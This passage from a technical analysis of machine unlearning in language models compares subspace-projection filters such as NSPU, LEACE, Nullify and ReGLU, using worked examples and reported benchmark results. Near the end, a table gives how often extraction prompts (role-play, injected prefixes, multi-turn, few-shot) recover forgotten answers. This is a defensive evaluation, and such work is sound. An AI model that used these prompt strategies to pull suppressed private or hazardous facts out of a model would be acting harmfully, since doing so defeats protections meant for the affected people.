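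Another way to keep a shared contrast is to use paired data. *EasySteer* provides a version of PCA that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from its two members. A contrast that is the same in every pair remains after this step, because the two members lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. Using this method for unlearning would require pairing each forget text with a similar text that lacks the unwanted content.

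### Centred directions and raw activations

Even when centred PCA finds useful directions, there is a mismatch if the filter then acts on raw activations, as NSPU's does. Let μ be the mean that centring subtracted. The filter's output can be written as

(I − αUUᵀ)v = v − αUUᵀ(v − μ) − αUUᵀμ

The term αUUᵀ(v − μ) reduces the variation that PCA measured. The term αUUᵀμ is a constant shift that the filter applies to every input, related to the forget set or not. This shift can be larger than the first term. Suppose that along one direction in U, activations for all kinds of text average 50 with a standard deviation of 1. A filter with α = 0.1 moves the average to 45, five standard deviations away, but reduces the standard deviation only to 0.9. Later layers then receive values that would have been very rare in training, even though the differences between texts are almost intact.

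An affine filter avoids the shift. It measures each activation from a reference mean m, such as the average over retain text or general public text:

v′ = v − αUUᵀ(v − m)

This filter equals the ordinary one plus the fixed vector αUUᵀm, so it adds almost no computation. With α = 1, it sets the component along U to its typical value instead of zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) similarly subtracts a baseline activation to isolate the concept-specific part of a hidden state.

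The affine filter can only remove directions that are in U, so H should be centred on m too. In the example with the offset, if retain activations average (0, 0, 0, 10), subtracting that vector from the forget activations restores the original four vectors with a zero at the end. The 95% rule then keeps two directions, including the concept. The affine filter turns the forget activation into (0.04, 0, −0.41, 10) and the retain activation into (−0.07, 0, 0.68, 10), which removes the concept and leaves the offset unchanged. Both activations lose most of their first coordinate because the forget set and the retain set share that direction.

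### Other ways to choose k

A common alternative to a variance threshold is to keep the directions before a sharp drop in the singular values. This makes the subspace more stable. When σₖ is much larger than σₖ₊₁, small changes in the data hardly move the subspace, but when the two are close, changing a few samples can swap one direction for another. But the sharpest drop can come before the direction that carries the concept. In the uncentred four-vector example, the squared singular values fall by a factor of 10 after the first direction and 2.5 after the second, so this method would keep one direction and miss the concept.

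Some spectra have no dominant directions. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that, in models fine-tuned on one dataset and then another, a linear probe on the activations could identify which dataset the model had been trained on more recently. The first principal component held less than 7% of the variance, and the first ten together held less than 30%. The datasets overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components. A linear probe can therefore easily detect a signal that PCA ranks far down its list of components.

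The split-half test of stability can also set k. If U₁ and U₂ hold the k directions from each half of the forget set, their agreement is

overlap = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and about k/d if they are unrelated, so an overlap of 0.09 would be impressive for k = 10 in 4,096 dimensions but no better than chance for k = 380. One would raise k until the added directions stop agreeing between the halves. This guards against fitting noise, but outlier directions and common sentence patterns are also stable, and would pass.

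The most direct way to choose k is to try several values and measure, for each one, how much the model forgets on forget questions kept out of H and how much it loses on retain text. He and colleagues do something similar for behaviour, trying k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 together with several strengths on a development set. For the problem of refusing harmless requests, they accept only settings in which the model refuses unsafe requests at least as often as before. The equivalent for unlearning is to choose the setting that makes the model forget most while keeping its loss on retain text within a fixed limit.

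Lizzo and Heck pick the smallest k beyond which performance on the forget and retain sets levels off. In their speech experiments, this was 8 for the SVD and 10 for pivoted QR. Larger values changed performance by less than 1%, even though the low-rank approximation kept getting closer to the original matrix. This is evidence against choosing k by explained variance, at least for weights.

How much the exact k matters also depends on how a method treats the last few directions. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) find that their method works well for any k from 128 to 1,024. They edit weights and remove leading directions from the update to protect other knowledge, but the reason the method tolerates different values of k is general. They reduce component i by the fraction 1 − λₖ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is its singular value. The strongest components almost vanish and the kth does not change,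 so a slightly larger or smaller k makes little difference. NSPU's filter instead applies the same strength to all k directions, including the kth, and leaves the next one unchanged.

With NSPU, the data owner would have to either run any test on held-out questions or provide the questions. A variance rule doesn't require such a test, which is probably its main attraction.

### Whether single components have a meaning

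Srivasthav P and colleagues describe the principal axes as approximating "dominant semantic factors" in the forget set. But each axis need not correspond to a single concept, such as a person's profession or birthplace, because PCA's components must be orthogonal, while the directions of concepts may not be. Suppose two independent concepts vary equally along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The principal components are then (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Each component mixes both concepts, although together they span the same plane as the concepts do.

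When two singular values are equal, even the components themselves are arbitrary, because any rotation of them within their plane fits the data equally well. The filter is indifferent to this. If R is any k-by-k rotation, then

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

so two people could label the directions of one subspace quite differently and still build the same filter. Pivoted QR shows the same thing on the uncentred four-vector example. Its first two directions are (0.97, 0.24, 0) and (−0.24, 0.97, 0), both of which mix wording with the concept, yet a filter that uses both removes the concept completely.

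Some components are readable. Sondej and colleagues passed principal components of Llama's activations through the model's output layer to see which words each made more likely. The forget set consisted of hazardous facts about biology. High-variance components corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA" or to common words such as "the" and "in", while low-variance ones corresponded to niche content such as a particular virus strain. A label like "virology" might therefore fit a leading component well, but removing that component would affect far more than the facts in the forget set.

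He and colleagues also found that the words most affected by single components included coherent groups related to the task. They tested separately whether the subspace matters, by replacing it with random subspaces of the same rank. A linear probe could still predict the model's behaviour from the random coordinates, and did so better at higher ranks. But editing along those directions had almost no effect, even when the overall change to the output scores was equally large. Only the subspace from the paired responses improved performance on all three of their tasks.

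## Separating forget directions from directions that other text shares

The leading directions of a forget set mostly reflect differences in grammar, format and general topic. Text that the model should still handle varies along many of the same directions, so a filter that removes them also harms the model's performance on that text. The remedies all use information beyond the forget set's variance.

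### How far the two sets overlap

Sondej and colleagues extracted principal components from the inputs to Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward networks on texts with hazardous facts about biology, then calculated how much of the variance of ordinary biology texts lay along those components. The top 50 accounted for 36.4% of it (30.5% in Qwen3.5-9B), and according to the first version of their paper, from June 2026, the top 10 accounted for 14.7% (10.7% in Qwen). Fifty directions are about 1.2% of the 4,096 available in Llama, so they account for about thirty times their proportional share. A full-strength filter with k = 50 would remove more than a third of the variance among harmless biology texts, which a figure caption in the paper incorrectly describes as "most" of the variance.

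The leading components also distinguish the two sets best in relative terms. Along the top components, the hazardous texts had 3.6 to 4.3 times the variance of the ordinary ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 times along the lowest components measured. The difference between the two sets' average activations was also 20 to 67 times better aligned with high-variance components than with low-variance ones. These ratios are evidence against Sondej and colleagues' conclusion that the leading components are shared and the low-variance ones are specific to the forget set. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a component chosen for its large variance on the forget texts will tend to have a high ratio for that reason alone. The leading components probably encode both the forget set's topic and much of the information the model uses on the retain set. If so, no cutoff on variance can separate the two.

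Unlearning gradients overlap even for single facts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the same researchers compared the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with the gradients for other facts. The cosine similarity reached 84% for another capital, but was only 7–10% for sentences like "water contains hydrogen". Most of the update for one capital is therefore shared with capitals in general.

Their method, RepSelect, keeps the leading components out of its weight updates, whereas NSPU's filter targets them. The first version computed the components from the forget set and counted the lack of a retain set as an advantage. The current version recommends computing them from the retain set's gradients and damping them more strongly. The reason is that, for a given disturbance of the retain set, the update that reduces the forget set's probability most is

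ΔW ∝ Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹

where G is the forget gradient, and Σ_a and Σ_g are the retain-set covariances of the layer's inputs and output gradients. Each direction is thus divided by its variance on retain data. With this change, the score for knowledge left after a relearning attack was 23.8% instead of 37.5% for facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B.

This strategy does not transfer directly to a filter. Training can make a large change along a low-variance direction, but a filter can only remove the existing component, which is small. Removing it matters only if later layers are very sensitive to that direction.

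The original model may not separate the forget and retain sets at all. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fitted a subspace to a classifier's retain-set features and measured how well it reconstructed features from each set. The errors for the two sets were very similar in the original classifier and differed clearly only in the reference classifier, which was retrained without the forget set. This was for forgetting whole classes, and the separation was weaker when the forget set consisted of individual samples, which is closer to a privacy request. If language models behave similarly, the two sets separate only in a retrained model that is too expensive to produce, so a method has to create the separation from overlapping activations.

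### Subtracting the retain subspace

Kodge and colleagues' method for image classifiers computes a subspace from each set and removes from the forget subspace what the two share. Let P_f and P_r be the matrices that project onto the forget and retain subspaces. The part to delete is

P_dis = P_f − P_f P_r = P_f(I − P_r)

This matrix removes the retain component of a hidden state v, then takes the forget component of what is left. If v lies entirely in the retain subspace, nothing is deleted. Kodge and colleagues also weight the directions in each subspace. A direction that holds a share s of the variance gets the weight cs / ((c − 1)s + 1), which equals s when c is 1 and approaches 1 as c grows. On ImageNet, the method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to below 1% and lowered accuracy on the others by about 1.5 points. But an image class is an easier target than a few facts about a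 person, because it has many samples and a label.

In the four-vector example, where the second coordinate carries the concept, suppose the retain activations are (3, 0, 1), (−3, 0, −1), (3, 0, −1) and (−3, 0, 1). The first coordinate accounts for 90% of their variance and the third for 10%. The uncentred forget directions were (0.995, 0, 0.104), which reflects wording, and (0, 1, 0), which is the concept. With both retain directions in P_r and full weights, the subtraction removes the wording direction and keeps the concept direction. The filter then changes the forget activation (4, 1, 0) to (4, 0, 0) and leaves every retain activation unchanged.

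The result depends on what PCA kept and on the size of the retain subspace. Centred PCA had already dropped the concept, so subtracting the retain subspace from its single direction leaves nothing to remove. If P_r covers only the first coordinate, subtracting it from the wording direction leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.104). An implementation that rescales this remainder to length 1 would delete the whole third coordinate, which retain text uses.

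Protecting the retain subspace also leaves part of the concept in place when the two overlap. A larger retain subspace protects more text but leaves more of the concept. Suppose the concept lies along (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) spans the retain subspace. The method removes only (0.384, 0.512), or 64%, from an activation of (0.6, 0.8), and the remaining 36% may be enough for later layers to recover the answer.

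Fang and colleagues turn the problem around in their method, LOFT, by choosing a subspace to keep. If f is the share of the forget-set variance inside the subspace and r the share of the retain-set variance, their objective comes down to minimising

J = f² + (1 − r)²

The classifier then keeps only the projection UUᵀv of each feature vector. LOFT computes the two covariance matrices once and doesn't use the data again. But keeping a small subspace deletes every direction outside it, including any that appear in neither set. This is riskier for a general-purpose language model than for a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

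For language models, the clearest evidence that protecting retain directions helps comes from weight editing. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) split a TOFU forget set into five successive requests, each covering two authors, and added orthogonal projections to several existing unlearning objectives. From the third request onwards, every objective preserved more utility with the projection than without it, in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and forgetting stayed at a similar level. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports utility of 0.69 on the 5% forget set, against 0.48 for the strongest earlier method, but it compares whole methods and so does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

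### Choosing directions by contrast

A simpler approach compares the averages. If μ_f and μ_r are the mean activations of the forget and retain sets, the direction to remove is

δ = μ_f − μ_r

divided by its length. In the example, μ_f is (0, 1, 0) and μ_r is (0, 0, 0), so δ is exactly the concept axis. The filter turns (4, 1, 0) into (4, 0, 0) and leaves (3, 0, 1) alone. The shared offset of 10 in a fourth coordinate, which ruined the uncentred decomposition, cancels in the subtraction. The large variation in wording cancels too, because it averages to zero in both sets.

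This averaging is imprecise with few samples. The wording coordinate has a variance of 10 in the forget set, so the mean of 20 questions would typically be off by about 0.7 along that coordinate, compared with the concept's contribution of 1. With 400 questions, the error would be about 0.16.

More data does not help if the two sets differ systematically in something besides the concept. For example, MuFU questions differ from the TOFU retain set by design, so much of the difference between their means would reflect style. Matched pairs reduce this problem. For a dataset of responses about animal abuse, Sondej and colleagues had a language model rewrite each example as a harmless one with nearly the same wording, such as by changing "torture" to "nurture". They used the rewritten texts to protect the model in the baseline methods and to measure damage, but the same pairs would suit a difference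 of means. For a privacy request, each question about the person could be paired with the same question about somebody else.

A difference of means also gives only one direction. Suppose the model represents facts about one person along (1, 0) and facts about another along (0, 1), and retain text has neither component. The mean difference points along (1, 1), and removing it turns the two activations into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Later layers could still tell the two people apart. Computing a separate difference for each person requires knowing which person each sample is about.

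*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses contrast to find several directions at once. It records activations for the same prompts in three conditions: a neutral one (H), one with a desirable answer (H⁺) and one with an undesirable answer (H⁻). It then applies the SVD to the two cross-covariance matrices

Ω⁺ = HᵀH⁺ / n  and  Ω⁻ = HᵀH⁻ / n

after centring. The edit projects each hidden state onto the leading directions of Ω⁺ and, separately, onto the trailing directions of Ω⁻, then adds the two results and rescales them. A direction that varies with the wording of the prompt has high covariance in both matrices. The projection for undesirable answers drops it, but the projection for desirable answers keeps it, so it survives in the sum. A direction that appears only with undesirable answers drops out of both. The method was built to make models more truthful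 and less biased. For unlearning, the memorised answer would be the undesirable one and a refusal or a plausible wrong answer the desirable one.

ReGLU, the method of Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, looks for directions with high variance on the forget set and low variance on the retain set. It takes the leading eigenvectors of

C = (1 − β)C_f − βC_r

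where C_f and C_r are the averages of hhᵀ over each set's layer outputs h, without centring, and β sets how much the retain set counts. If the columns of Q are orthonormal, the trace of QᵀCQ is the weighted size of the forget set's projection minus that of the retain set's. The top eigenvectors make this difference as large as possible.

The choice of β can decide whether this finds the concept. In the example with β = 0.5, the direction (0.894, 0, 0.447) has the largest eigenvalue, 0.75. It mixes two coordinates that both sets use, and the concept comes second with 0.5. With β = 0.6, the shared directions have negative eigenvalues, and only the concept's is positive (0.4). Keeping only directions with positive eigenvalues would give the right subspace at β = 0.6 but include one extra direction at β = 0.5.

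Xiao and colleagues use Q to initialise a small trainable addition to the weights, BA, with B = Q and A = QᵀW, where W is the original weight matrix. At the start, this addition outputs QQᵀh, the same projection that a filter would subtract. Training then changes BA, with a penalty ‖BᵀP‖² that keeps its outputs away from the main retain directions P. They evaluate the result with TOFU's forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference on the forget set. A value near 1 means the test finds no difference.

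For Llama-2-7B and the 10% forget set, the logarithm of forget quality was −1.1 with ReGLU and −7.5 with the best other initialisation, using the same training loss. All models in the comparison kept at least 95% of their original utility. With a different loss, ReGLU reached only −13.3, barely better than the −13.8 of that loss alone. A well-chosen subspace was thus not enough by itself, and these results provide little evidence about a filter used without further training.

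### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE gives each hidden state x a label z, which here is 1 for forget text and 0 for retain text. It defines z as erased when no linear classifier trained on x can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores x and always outputs the same prediction. This must hold for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The condition is met if and only if the two groups have the same mean activation.

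Let μ be the overall mean, Σ the overall covariance and δ the difference between the group means as before. An edit of the form x′ = x − A(x − μ) makes the means equal if

Aδ = δ

Many matrices satisfy this, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. Row i of A, written aᵢ, must satisfy aᵢᵀδ = δᵢ, and it adds aᵢᵀΣaᵢ to the expected squared change. Minimising each row separately gives aᵢ = δᵢΣ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), and therefore

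x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The same formula comes from whitening the data (multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has equal variance), projecting out the whitened δ orthogonally, and undoing the whitening. In the original coordinates, the projection is oblique because it measures each activation along Σ⁻¹δ but subtracts a multiple of δ.

For example, suppose two coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and the group means differ only in the second, so δ = (0, 1). An orthogonal affine filter sets the second coordinate to its mean for every text. LEACE sets it to its best linear prediction from the first coordinate, which is half the first coordinate when both are measured from their means. Both filters make the group means equal, but LEACE's expected squared change is 0.5 instead of 1 because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first predicts.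 In the four-vector example, the concept is uncorrelated with the other coordinates, so the two filters are the same.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, but it doesn't limit the accuracy of every threshold. Suppose that after erasure all retain activations are 0 along some direction, while a quarter of the forget activations are −3 and the rest are 1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction, yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

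The guarantee also covers only the labeled attribute. With forget and retain labels, LEACE removes linear information about whether a text belongs to the forget set, but the birthplace "Lisbon" may still be readable from the hidden state. Labels for people or answers would target such information more directly, and with c categories LEACE removes up to c − 1 directions. However, someone would have to annotate every sample with the attribute to be erased, and for private facts the annotations would themselves contain those facts.

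### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, need not be orthogonal, and many correspond to recognisable topics. One can compare how strongly each feature activates on forget and retain text and select those specific to the forget set, instead of ranking directions by variance. QR decomposition then turns the selected directions into orthonormal columns for U.

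*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses this selection in its method, SSPU. SSPU builds one subspace from features relevant to the forget topic and another from irrelevant features, then trains the weights so that activations on forget text move towards the irrelevant subspace. The main tests concerned knowledge useful for cyberattacks, a broad topic that a dictionary is likely to cover, but a dictionary probably has no feature for a private individual mentioned in a few documents. Delisle and Tan found that the massive activations that distort PCA also affect the training of these autoencoders, so the dictionary needs the same checks as the principal components.

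### Nullify

*Nullify* (October 2026) combines contrast with protection of the retain directions and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds a vector to the hidden states of a prompt. The vector should be close to zero for retained questions and should move the model towards "I don't know" for forget questions.

*Nullify* computes the direction r by averaging the last hidden state over the forget questions with their memorised answers, then subtracting the average over the same questions with "I don't know". The direction points from abstaining to answering, and the subtraction largely removes the effect of the questions' wording.

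A projector then protects retained questions. Let the columns of H_k be the hidden states at the end of each retained prompt. The method computes the eigenvectors of H_kH_kᵀ and keeps those with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of V, so that

P = VVᵀ

removes the directions in which retained prompts are large. With the default setting, V contains 75% of all directions, or 3,072 of the 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

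The last step finds a matrix D that maps the projected forget prompts, PH_f, onto r. It minimises

‖DPH_f − R‖² + λ‖DP‖²

where every column of R is r. The λ term makes this a ridge regression, which keeps the entries of the matrix small and has a closed-form solution. At each chosen layer, the intervention takes the hidden state h at the end of the user's prompt and adds αDPh to every position in the prompt. The strength α is negative, −2 by default, so the change points towards "I don't know".

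Because all columns of R are the same, the solution always has the form DP = rwᵀ for some vector w. The added vector is therefore α(wᵀh)r, a multiple of r in which only the factor wᵀh depends on the prompt. This factor acts as a linear score for how much a prompt resembles the forget set, close to 1 for forget questions and close to 0 for retained ones. This makes the method more similar to gated steering than to deleting a subspace.

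On TOFU's 10% forget set with Llama-2-7B, *Nullify* reports a forget quality of 0.58, compared with 0.47 and 0.45 for the two best competing methods. Utility was 0.62, the same as for the retrained reference model. On the 5% set, forget quality was 0.96 and utility was again 0.62. Preparing and evaluating one configuration took 5.2 minutes on a single GPU. On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from news articles, the score for forgotten knowledge fell from 0.63 to 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the retrained reference. The score for retained knowledge was 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the reference. A privacy measure whose ideal value is 0 improved from −98.71 to −5.18.

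The small differences in forget quality mean little. At a p-value of either 0.45 or 0.58, the test cannot distinguish the model from the reference. Forget quality also depends on the settings. On the 5% set, changing λ from 10 to 5 lowered it from 0.96 to 0.63, and cutting the share of directions in V from 75% to 60% lowered it to 0.39, even with the best strength for each setting. The experimenters chose the strength separately for each benchmark.

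#### The limits of "no effect"

*Nullify* claims that the intervention has, by construction, no effect on retained queries. This would hold exactly only if retained prompts had no component in the directions that V keeps. But the paper assumes many more retained prompts than dimensions, so their activations generally have some component in every direction and no exact null space exists. The projector only makes the effect small, with no guarantee for retained questions that differ from those in H_k.

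The results show signs of this effect. On the 10% set, the average probability of the correct answer to retained questions was 0.88, against 0.99 for both the original model and the retrained reference. A drop of this size in one score would lower the reference's utility by less than 1%, because utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores and depends mostly on the low ones. The damage was easier to see in Qwen3-8B, where the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on the retain set (ROUGE-L) was 0.80, against 1.00 for the reference, and utility was 0.57, against 0.60.

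#### What happens without the projector

The ablation on the 5% set is the most relevant result for NSPU, which has no protection comparable to the projector P. Replacing P with the identity matrix reduced utility to 0.36 at a strength of only −0.3 and to 0.01 at −1.0, while the complete method kept it at 0.62 at −2.0. Without the projector, the regression is fitted only to forget prompts, so its score can depend on features that all prompts share, and the vector r then pushes every prompt.

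Protecting a small part of the space was enough. Utility stayed at 0.61 when V contained 90% of the directions and the projector removed only the 410 or so with the largest eigenvalues. Retained prompts therefore seem to overlap with forget prompts mainly in a few hundred directions, which fits the concentration that Sondej and colleagues measured.

Another ablation replaced r with a random vector of the same length. Forget quality dropped from 0.96 to 0.47, and utility was 0.60. Since 0.47 is still statistically indistinguishable from the reference, pushing forget prompts in almost any direction seems to disrupt recall, and much of the method's success comes from choosing which prompts to push.

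This ablation is indirect evidence about the plain filter. Nullify adds a steering vector rather than deleting a subspace, and that vector can be larger than the component it is meant to counter. A projection with α between 0 and 1 can only shrink components already in the activation, so leaving out retain protection might do less damage than it did in the ablation. The result makes overlap a serious concern for NSPU, but measuring the harm would require an experiment with NSPU's own filter.

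#### Extracting the forgotten answers

The experimenters also tried to extract answers with about 11,200 prompts of six types. They counted how often the output contained the exact correct answer.

| Prompt type | Original model | With Nullify | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns | 0.405 | 0.128 | 0.085 |
| Injected prefix | 0.633 | 0.222 | 0.087 |
| Playing a role | 0.434 | 0.111 | 0.071 |
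| Part of the answer given | 0.202 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Fill-in or multiple choice | 0.285 | 0.030 | 0.210 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.388 | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| Mean of the six | 0.391 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The mean equals that of the retrained reference only because two types fall well below the reference and offset the other four. On multiple-choice questions, the share was 0.030, against 0.210 for the reference. A model that had never seen the forget set would still guess some of these answers, so the low share is a sign of suppression rather than missing knowledge. When asked plainly, the model still gave about a quarter of the answers (0.253, down from 0.975), three times the reference's 0.085. For paraphrased questions, the share was 0.218, against the reference's 0.128. All these tests used fixed templates, and the paper does not cover attackers who adapt their prompts or can switch the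 intervention off.

### The data each remedy needs

NSPU builds its filter from anonymised forget data alone, while every remedy above needs more. Subtracting a retain subspace requires retain activations, and a difference of means or ReGLU's balanced covariance requires them in a form comparable with the forget activations. LEACE needs a label for each sample. SSPU needs a trained autoencoder as well as forget and retain text. Nullify uses a large collection of retained prompts and the original questions with their answers, which NSPU keeps from the operator.

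Public text could serve as a retain set without exposing anyone's private data. Xiao and colleagues use Wikipedia text this way when removing hazardous knowledge. Public text would protect grammar and common topics, but it would protect the texts most similar to the forget set less, such as questions in the same format about other people. A filter is most likely to damage the model's handling of these similar texts, and a company's own examples of them may be as private as the forget set.

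Anonymisation adds a further difficulty because NSPU's forget activations are estimates from the aligner, while activations for public text would come directly from the model. Any systematic error in the aligner would then appear in the difference of means as if it were part of the forgotten content. An operator could largely cancel this error by anonymising the public text with the same tool and passing its activations through the same aligner. This would keep the forget set private, but it would require retain data, which NSPU's filter currently does not use.

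## Building the filter and placing it in the model

To see what the filter I − αUUᵀ does, split a hidden state v into the part inside the forget subspace, UUᵀv, and the part at right angles to it, (I − UUᵀ)v. The filtered state is then

v′ = (1 − α)UUᵀv + (I − UUᵀ)v

The filter, I − αUUᵀ, multiplies every component inside the subspace by 1 − α and leaves every component outside it unchanged. Srivasthav P and colleagues give this matrix in their main text, but their appendix, which derives it again as a theoretical guarantee, misprints it as I − αv_inUUᵀ, where v_in is the activation. The derivation factors out v_in but also leaves it in the second term, where a column of d numbers cannot multiply a d-by-d matrix from the left. Even the corrected derivation guarantees only how the filter changes components along U, not that the knowledge to be removed lies there.

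### How much a weak filter changes

The filter moves v by α‖UUᵀv‖. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the change in length is at most α‖v‖. The exact relation is

‖v′‖² = ‖v‖² − α(2 − α)‖UUᵀv‖²

If α is 0.01 and the forget component holds 9% of the squared length, the vector becomes 0.09% shorter. These are realistic values for NSPU, whose strengths are mostly tiny. They vary with the model and with the share of TOFU questions mixed into the forget set:

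| Model | 5% TOFU | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.0103 | 0.0353 | 0.0380 | 0.0405 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.010 | 0.315 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Llama-13B | 0.0115 | 0.0097 | 0.0290 | 0.0325 |

Fourteen of the sixteen values are below 0.1. Mistral's value jumps from 0.010 to 0.315 and back, which might be due to a misplaced decimal point. If 0.315 is correct, the best strength depends unpredictably on the forget set. Finding it, like choosing k, would require testing on the original forget questions.

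With α below 1, the filter destroys no information, because multiplying v′ by I + (α/(1 − α))UUᵀ recovers v exactly. For Llama-7B at 5%, this multiplication enlarges the forget component by 1.04%. Srivasthav P and colleagues describe the filter as "projecting away any information", which is accurate only at α = 1, a setting they advise against because it harms the model's general abilities.

A filter at 1% strength can still change answers, for instance because filtering uncentred activations adds a constant shift. In the earlier example, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1, this shift is half a standard deviation. If it causes most of the effect, the filter disturbs the model on all text instead of removing what is specific to the forget set.

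### One block, the whole stream, or many layers

NSPU applies its filter "typically following the feed-forward network", which could mean either on the feed-forward output m(ℓ) alone or on the whole sum h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

The difference can be large. Suppose that along one forget direction the incoming stream has a component of 5, attention adds 1 and the feed-forward network adds 2. A full-strength filter on the feed-forward output removes only the 2, leaving 6. Of that 6, 5 comes through the skip connection, which carries h(ℓ−1) unchanged into the sum. A full-strength filter on the stream after the addition leaves 0. The directions should also be computed from activations at the point where the filter acts, because the directions along which one block's output varies may not be the main directions of the accumulated stream.

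Even a filter on the whole residual stream removes the directions in U only at the point where it is applied. A later feed-forward network can recompute the fact from information outside U, such as the rest of the question, and write it back along the same directions.

If the filter acts only on the last token, attention in later layers can also restore the fact by copying it from the unfiltered states of earlier tokens. NSPU's filter is an adapter layer that acts on every token, which prevents direct copying along U. But its directions come from a single vector per sample, and at the token for a person's name the fact may lie along other directions. A later attention head could read it there and write it into the final token's state. Recording ‖Uᵀh‖ at each layer after the filter, with the filter on and off, would measure how much comes back.

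In NSPU, there may be no later layer to restore what the filter removes. Srivasthav P and colleagues say they place the filter at the final hidden layer. If they count from zero, layer 31 is the last of Mistral's 32 layers and layer 39 is the last of Llama-13B's 40. In that case, only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow, so the filter is close to a direct edit of the scores for the next word. Ignoring normalisation, a correct word that gets 20 points of its score through the forget subspace loses 0.2 points at α = 0.01, which is enough to change the answer if it was leading by less than that.

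Placing filters at several layers helps when later layers write the removed component back. If every filter uses the same U and nothing writes to the subspace between filters, their effects multiply. With α = 0.3 at five layers, 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the component remains. The strength used for Llama-7B, α = 0.0103 at all 32 layers, would leave 72%.

If each layer after the first filter adds back 0.2 of the original component, the five filters leave 52% of it. A single full-strength filter at the first of the five layers would leave 80% by the fifth, because nothing removes the later additions. A single full-strength filter at the fifth layer would leave nothing, but the earlier layers would already have used the component. If each layer instead has its own U with 100 directions, five filters can affect up to 500 directions, which increases the risk to retain text.

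### What normalisation does to a shortened vector

Current models normalise a copy of the hidden state before each attention or feed-forward block. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The block therefore receives the direction of the hidden state but not its length.

Normalisation after the filter can undo part of its effect. If a hidden state lay entirely inside the forget subspace, a filter with α below 1 would only shorten it, and normalisation would give the next block the same input as without the filter. For v = (3, 4), with the first coordinate as the forget direction, a filter with α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the original becomes (0.60, 0.80) and the filtered one becomes (0.35, 0.94). The forget component has fallen by 41% instead of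 50%, and the other component has grown by 17%.

The same filter turns (40, 3) into (20, 3). After scaling, the forget part is less than 1% below its original value, while the other part has nearly doubled. A large shared mean or an outlier direction in U can produce this pattern, which makes the nominal strength a poor guide to what the next block receives.

Normalisation acts on a copy of the stream, so the stream itself stays shorter and later layers' contributions are larger relative to it. Turani and colleagues argue that changes in length destabilise normalisation and attention in later layers, and their method keeps the length fixed. Their argument matters most for large edits, but fourteen of NSPU's sixteen strengths shorten a vector by less than 9% even in the worst case.

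### Folding the filter into the weights

A filter can sometimes become part of an existing weight matrix, with no separate step at run time. The last operation in a feed-forward network multiplies an intermediate vector z by an output matrix W, so m = Wz. With F for the filter,

Fm = F(Wz) = (FW)z

Replacing W with FW has exactly the same effect as filtering that block's output, for every input, provided F also multiplies any bias vector the block adds. But it is not equivalent to filtering the residual stream, because h(ℓ−1) and a(ℓ) are added without passing through W. In the example with components of 5, 1 and 2, it leaves a component of 6.

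One can filter the stream by editing the matrices that read from it. Let R be such a matrix, with the learned gains already multiplied into it. Replacing R with RF removes the forget component from its input. The result equals that of filtering before normalisation, multiplied by ‖Fh‖/‖h‖, which lies between 1 − α and 1. Filtering the input to every later layer this way takes many edits. It also filters what those layers write along U, which a single filter on the stream would leave unchanged.

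If NSPU's filter acts on the stream after the last layer, the only matrix left to edit is the output matrix. Compared with filtering the stream directly, folding the filter into that matrix would change every word score by the same factor, at most 1/(1 − α). The ranking of the words would stay the same, so a model that always picks the top word would give the same answers.

Folding makes the filter harder to switch off, but anyone who knows U and α can still reverse a filter with α below 1, apart from rounding errors. Quantization might also undo a folded filter, because weights stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values per scale, and rounding could erase much of a 1% change. A separate filter that acts on the quantized model's activations avoids this problem.

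Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit the reading side of image classifiers at five depths. Their method, DAMP, computes the mean activation of each class at each stage. From the forgotten class's mean, it subtracts everything that a combination of the retained classes' means can reproduce, and it rescales the remainder to length 1. With these directions as the orthonormal columns of Q, the weights of the next operation become

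W′ = W(I − αQQᵀ)

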